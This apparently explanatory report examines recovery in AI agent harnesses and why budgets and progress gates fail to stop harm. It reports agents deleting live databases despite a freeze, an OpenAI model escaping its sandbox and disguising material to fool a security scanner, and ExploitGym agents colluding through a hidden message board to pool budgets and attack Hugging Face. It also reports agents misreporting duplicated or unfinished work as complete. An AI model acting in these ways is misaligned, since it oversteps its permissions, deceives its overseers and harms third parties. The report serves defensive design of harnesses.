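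A detector for repeated calls caught 75% of duplicated effects but only 41% of all harm, because a wrong order or a deletion may be the first call of its kind. Trofimov and Novikov therefore recommend comparing the state of the records with the task and limiting what a recovering agent may change. They also point to an older technique, in which the harness holds back a block's changes until the whole block has succeeded.

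Reversing the completed half is sometimes possible, but the reversal is a new action that can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a local record can't retract a message somebody has already received.

### Actions whose outcome is unknown

If a time limit expires while the agent is waiting for a reply, the request may have failed, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or it may still be on its way. The harness cannot distinguish these cases because it has received no reply in any of them.

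*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 trials that deliberately created these situations, using simulated services and nine recent models. When the request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action 0.5% of the time, because they checked before trying again. They duplicated it 56% of the time when the first request was still on its way. In those cases they checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and both requests took effect.

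Li proves that no policy based only on observation is safe, however carefully the agent checks, if the service can't recognise a repeated request and nobody knows how long a request can be delayed. A lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one arrives. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it. If the original was only delayed and arrives after the resend, the action happens twice.

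Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got the right number of actions 99% of the time. When delays ranged up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got the right number only 84% of the time.

The more reliable remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request. The service carries out at most one request with each key, so sending the request again does no harm. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, keys supplied by the model did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new keys. The harness should therefore create the key itself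 and store it before sending the request.

Taken together, these findings suggest the following procedure for a harness that resumes a run:

1. List every action that the harness sent out before the stop, including those that never got a reply.
2. Check each one against the service's own records and label it as done, not done or unknown.
3. Leave completed actions alone. Repeat an action that is not done only if no earlier request could still arrive.
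4. For an unknown action, send the request again with its original key if the service supports keys. Otherwise wait out the longest possible delay, if that is known, and check again.
5. If the outcome is still unknown, continue only with work that doesn't depend on it, and refer the action to a person.

The three labels come from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), who built a wrapper that checks the result before allowing a retry. In 300 simulated runs with one small model, the wrapper reduced duplicates but had little effect on task success. Li tried a similar wrapper with four newer models, and it changed little because the stronger models already checked the result themselves.

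Choosing between waiting, retrying and moving on can be hard for an agent, because time spent on one uncertain action may cause it to miss the deadline for another. Zhu and colleagues gave two models advice from a planning program at each step. With the advice, the models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 of 58 with the evidence alone. The planner had information on every possible hidden state and delay in the simulation, and few real services publish anything comparable. In a separate test without language models, simpler rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 tasks.

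### Budgets and approvals after a restart

When a run resumes, the harness has to restore its retry count as well as its token use. Many harnesses keep the retry count in the program's memory, and van Dongen (2026) points out in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* that it disappears when the program crashes. A limit of three attempts then allows up to three more attempts after each crash. Restate, which published the article, sells an alternative to saved states, but the fault follows directly from where the count is stored.

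Budgets for single subtasks are particularly easy to lose, because some harnesses, such as the UK institute's Inspect, restore only a run's overall totals. Chen and colleagues avoid this by permanently recording each grant under the subtask's identity. Inspect also doesn't count the time between the saved state and the restart toward the time limit, which makes sense for a research test. In Chen and colleagues' airline example, recovery must still meet the original deadline, because the customer has a flight to catch.

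One-time approvals need the same care. Suppose a person approves a single payment and the harness crashes while making it. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, prohibits the harness from automatically restoring a used approval. It also distinguishes "no dispatch" from "no effect". If the records prove that the request never left, the payment did not happen, but if the request left and no result came back, the payment may have gone through. The person may have to approve the payment again, which is a minor inconvenience compared with paying twice.

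A restart can also leave two agents running at once. Van Dongen describes a process that everyone presumed dead but that resumes writing while its replacement is running. The harness can prevent this by numbering the attempts and rejecting anything from an older one. Tools may also change during a long pause. In van Dongen's example, a fraud check switches from scoring transactions from 0 to 10 to scoring them from 0 to 100. An agent that received a 10, the most suspicious score, before the pause could mistake it for a safe score after resuming.

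### Partial results and handing over

Agents are unreliable at reporting what they have left behind. In 90% of the trials in which Li found a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also left the report's section for uncertain actions empty. The harness should therefore write the report from its own records and those of the services, and include the agent's account only as a comment. For the airline customer, the report might look like this.

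| Part of the request | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the old flight | The airline's records show it as cancelled | Done |
| Book the new flight | Request sent, no reply, no booking found so far | Unknown |
| Email the customer | No request sent | Not started |

The report should also include why the run stopped, how much it used and when the next deadline falls. The instruction in the second row is to contact the airline before booking again. Calling the task "failed" in a summary would encourage a second booking, and calling it "mostly complete" might leave the customer without a flight. Zhu and colleagues count unknown outcomes and handovers separately from completed tasks for this reason. In Agent libOS, Zhang gives a run with an unresolved action the status "needs attention", and the system won't continue it automatically.

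Some safeguards make agents less likely to hand over to an operator. In one of the harnesses that Li tested, the agent was told that the harness would verify the outcome before any identical retry. When requests were still in transit, GPT-6 Sol's rate of asking for help then fell from 12% of trials to 3%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness's check couldn't detect those requests either. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of trials and duplicated 13% of actions, compared with about 30% when they could check for themselves.

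The operator in these trials always knew the truth and normally answered within 15 simulated minutes. A real operator may be asleep, so the harness should suspend the run until the operator replies, as it would when waiting for any other outside reply. If the operator decides to continue the work, any extra tokens should come as a new grant with its own limit, and the agent should start from the verified records instead of its old conversation.

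## Harms that limits and gates do not prevent

Most of the losses described so far were wasted money, wasted time or duplicated work. Owners may also hope that limits and gates will prevent worse harm, since an agent that stops early has fewer chances to do damage. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Harm grows with the resources a run uses, so a small run can do only a small amount of harm.
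2. The harness counts everything that the run uses.
3. If a check confirms that the agent has made progress, the owner would find that progress acceptable.

If all three held, an owner could limit the harm just by limiting the run. Documented cases contradict each of them, although harm grows with the length of a run in some important situations.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, uses similar reasoning to propose that governments limit how many steps an agent may take on its own, to prevent catastrophes as large as human extinction. Osogami assumes that each single action is harmless in normal conditions, because developers can identify and exclude harmful ones. A few actions in combination add little risk, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions that an agent has optimised is safe. In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take *T* steps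 if experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 steps have very low risk. One advantage of counting actions is that they are easy to observe, unlike the state of the world they affect.

Gathering the evidence for each extension would be slow. After *n* harmless runs, an owner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in *n* such runs would do harm. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 harmless runs. Assuming that single actions are harmless is a bigger problem.

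### Damage that takes one step

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a freeze on all changes and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Evidently, the software enforced neither the freeze nor the approval requirement.

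The account comes mainly from posts by Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the product, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its system for restoring data, and starting work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. None of these measures limits the length of a run or checks its progress.

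A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's account that a coding agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single API call, causing a 30-hour outage. According to the founder's explanation in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the cloud provider, Railway, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its API didn't require confirmation. The founder also said that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live environment from the test environment.

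Railway's dashboard already delayed every such deletion by 48 hours so that a customer could undo it. But agents tend to use the API, as Abdelwahab notes on the company's blog, and the API deleted data immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back and that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

No practical limit would have prevented either deletion, because each took one step and even the smallest useful budget allows that. A progress gate after that step could only have reported the damage. If a run takes at most *n* steps and the worst possible step does harm *h*, the run's total harm is at most *nh*. A limit reduces *n*, which works well when *h* is small. The accounting agent's calls cost a little over three dollars each, so a cap of 100 calls would have kept the 50,000-dollar loss below about 350 dollars. For PocketOS, *h* was everything the company had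 stored. Narrow permissions and delayed deletion reduce *h* itself. With a 48-hour delay, the worst result of a mistaken deletion is the trouble of undoing it, if somebody notices in time.

### What a shorter run does reduce

A limit does lower the chance that a harmful step ever happens. If each step has a probability *p* of doing harm, the probability of at least one harmful act in *n* steps is

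1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent commits one harmful act per 10,000 steps on average, the risk of at least one is 2% in a run of 200 steps, about 10% in 1,000 steps and 63% in 10,000 steps. A step limit reduces this risk even if the owner doesn't know in advance what the harmful act might be, which is an advantage over permissions.

A limit reduces risk only if it prevents steps the agent would otherwise have taken. An owner whose job needs 10,000 steps has to accept the risk of 10,000 steps or leave the job unfinished. The gain is clearest for stuck runs, because their steps carry risk and produce nothing. A progress gate that stops a stuck run early reduces the owner's risk and saves money.

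The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky, but later steps may be riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and in one case it found a way past the restriction after an hour. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, though further training improved this. If risk rises during a run for either reason, a limit prevents the riskiest steps.

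### Whether a cap that blocks an attack also blocks ordinary work

A limit can be an obstacle to harms that take many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. The model completed 22 steps on average, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

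AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A lower cap would have blocked every complete attack in these tests, but an agent could do plenty of damage without finishing all the steps.

The same cap would also block ordinary long jobs, because a token count doesn't show whether a job is an attack or a repair. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete the task. In both sets, the tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to human time. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A cap below 30 million tokens would therefore stop many software jobs that take a person 20 hours, though individual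 tasks vary widely around this trend and some would still fit.

The case for treating a resource limit as a safety measure is strongest when the job needs far fewer resources than the harm the owner fears. The airline and retail tasks in the previous section typically used about 180,000 tokens each without an attack. An owner could cap such an agent at 300,000 tokens, a hundredth of what the simulated attack required, and lose little ordinary work.

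For longer jobs, lowering the cap adds protection only slowly. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of roughly 5.4 points per doubling. Halving the 50-million budget would therefore lower success only to about 25%, and reducing success to 5% would require cutting the budget by a factor of 25.

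A spending cap would have to be very low to make a difference. AISI's runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens in a day, enough for at least 40 such runs, although the models and prices differ.

A fixed cap also restricts agents less as models improve. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest narrow cyber tasks under the same cap. Those tasks take an expert at least eight hours, or 30 times as long. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. An owner who relies on a cap to block long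 attacks would therefore have to retest it with each new model.

These results come from simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attack on a well-defended network might need far more tokens, or fail at any budget.

### Many small runs

Per-agent step limits do not cap the total risk from many agents. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, fifty agents taking 200 steps each have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, the same as one agent taking 10,000 steps. Each agent stays within its own limit and has only a 2% risk, so none looks dangerous on its own. A shared budget would count their steps together, but only if the harness can identify the agents as part of one run.

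Fifty short runs can be safer than one long run if risk builds up as a run goes on. Suppose the probability of a harmful act at each step rises steadily from zero at the start of a run to 1 in 5,000 at step 10,000. A single run of 10,000 steps has a 63% risk of at least one harmful act, while fifty runs of 200 steps, each starting fresh, have a combined risk of about 2%. Dividing a job into separate runs may be worthwhile, but only if each run starts fresh. If agents can pass on what they have learned, the division loses that benefit, and together the agents may do things that none of them could do alone.

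In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task and budget, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

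The agents in effect pooled their budgets. The agent that started the board gave its research notes to another agent that had the same task and far more budget left, so the work could continue after the first agent's budget ran out. Other agents looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. An agent near its limit had less to lose by agreeing, so the limits may have made these experiments easier to arrange.

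METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents also didn't act independently. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. The total number of steps is a poor guide to the risk in a group like this, because one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do.

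Osogami raises a related objection to limits on computing power. It isn't clear what counts as a single run, because several people can run the same agent in parallel and one run can store results for another to use. The proposal to limit steps has the same problem. On the message board, a line of work continued across many agents, so counting any one agent's steps would not have shown the full length of the work.

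A cap on the whole experiment would probably not have helped much, because it would have had to allow tens of thousands of legitimate test runs, and the agents on the board accounted for only a small fraction of those. A progress gate, which ends a run after a set number of steps without verified progress, might have helped more. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so a gate could have stopped many of them early. Choosing a progress signal would have been difficult, since an agent working on a very hard task may also go a long time without verifiable progress.

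Stopping the runs reduced the harm, even after the attack had begun. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them before they had used up their budgets. Activity on the board fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The details are uncertain because METR had to rely on other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the records.

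Agents have also tried to change or bypass limits they could access, as OpenAI found with its sandbox. A harness should therefore keep its counters and settings where no agent can write to them.

### Real progress by forbidden means

A progress gate checks whether the work has advanced, but an agent can advance it in a way its owner has forbidden. In the sandbox case, OpenAI had asked its model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model being trained. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. Under the contest's instructions, entrants submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instructions instead. Earlier models had given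 up on this part of the task when the sandbox blocked them.

The improvement was real, and several later record-setting entries cite it. A gate that measured the number of training steps would have correctly passed the work. The violation was in where the model sent the result, which such a gate would not have checked.

A rule against long stretches without progress might have stopped this run by accident, since the model spent an hour looking for a way out while its training result presumably stayed the same. But it would also stop an agent that spent an hour honestly searching for a fault.

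In another case, OpenAI's model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised the material and told the user in its comments that it did this to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it for the user to examine. When the company replayed a small set of earlier runs, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The harm was small only because the command timed out before it could execute, which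 suggests that a monitor designed for long sequences can still miss a single destructive step. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original behaviour.

An agent can also follow every rule and still do harm if the owner has stated the wrong goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its data-storage bill by 30%, and a gate compares the bill with last month's. The agent deletes the old backups, and the bill falls by a third. The evidence is accurate, so the gate passes the work. It doesn't check for the backups because nobody had said that they mattered.

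The owner could add a rule against deleting backups, which a monitor can enforce as a safety property. But such rules prevent only harms that somebody anticipated. Researchers have studied more general methods, such as penalising an agent for any action that makes earlier states of the world unreachable. Osogami observes that these methods have mostly worked in simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require access to the state of the environment. When an agent has access to a company's real systems, a person who knows what the company needs still has to review the plan before the agent does anything irreversible.

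### What has to stand beside them

Each of these gaps calls for a different control.

| What gets through | Example | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting damage from one cheap step | The deleted databases | Narrow permissions, separate test and live systems, delayed deletion, approval of irreversible actions |
| Harm spread over many small runs | The attack on Hugging Face | Isolation between agents, one count across related runs, a way to stop them all at once |
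| Real progress by forbidden means | The NanoGPT submission | Isolation from outside networks, review of the run as a whole |
| Success at the wrong goal | The deleted backups | A person's review of the plan and of irreversible actions |

Isolation has to cover shared services as well as the agents' own machines. The ExploitGym agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software from the same internal store and used it to exchange messages. Permissions have to apply to every route into a system. Railway's delay covered actions people took in the dashboard but not actions agents took through the API. The Replit case showed that an instruction in the prompt does not restrict what an agent is able to do.

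Reviewing single actions works best when there are few of them. In most jobs, deletions, payments and public posts are rare enough for a reviewer to consider each one properly. In the NanoGPT case, a reviewer who knew about the Slack instruction would have needed to see only the public submission. Such a reviewer would find it harder to recognise the model's attempts to disguise material from the scanner, so OpenAI added a monitor for the whole run.

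Defenders of limits and gates reply that nobody competent intended them to work alone. In Agent libOS, the research prototype described earlier, an operation must meet several conditions before it goes ahead, including that the agent has permission for that resource, the operation falls within the task's scope, a policy or a person approves it, and the budget covers it. Zhang writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures", so an agent with most of its tokens left has no more right to delete a database than one with none. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission either.

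Combining controls can reduce risk a great deal, even if each is mediocre. Suppose again that an agent attempts one harmful act per 10,000 steps. If permissions block 90% of these and a reviewer catches 80% of the rest, one harmful act gets through per 500,000 steps. Over a run of 10,000 steps, the two controls reduce the risk of harm from 63% to 2%. A limit of 200 steps would reduce it just as much, but the controls leave the agent enough steps to finish the job. With both controls and the limit, the risk is about 0.04%.

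That calculation assumes that the reviewer is just as likely to catch the acts that permissions fail to block as any others. This is doubtful, because a model that keeps trying after each refusal tends to end up with the actions that no control stops. The combined protection is then weaker than calculated, though still better than a limit alone.

The defenders' reply is fair to a design like Zhang's, but it doesn't help an owner who has set only a budget. Setting only a budget is tempting because a cap is a single number, while permissions require someone to work out everything the agent may touch. Permissions and approvals have to stop a harmful action before it happens, because many effects on outside systems can't be reversed. A limit can still prevent further damage by ending a run that has already gone wrong.
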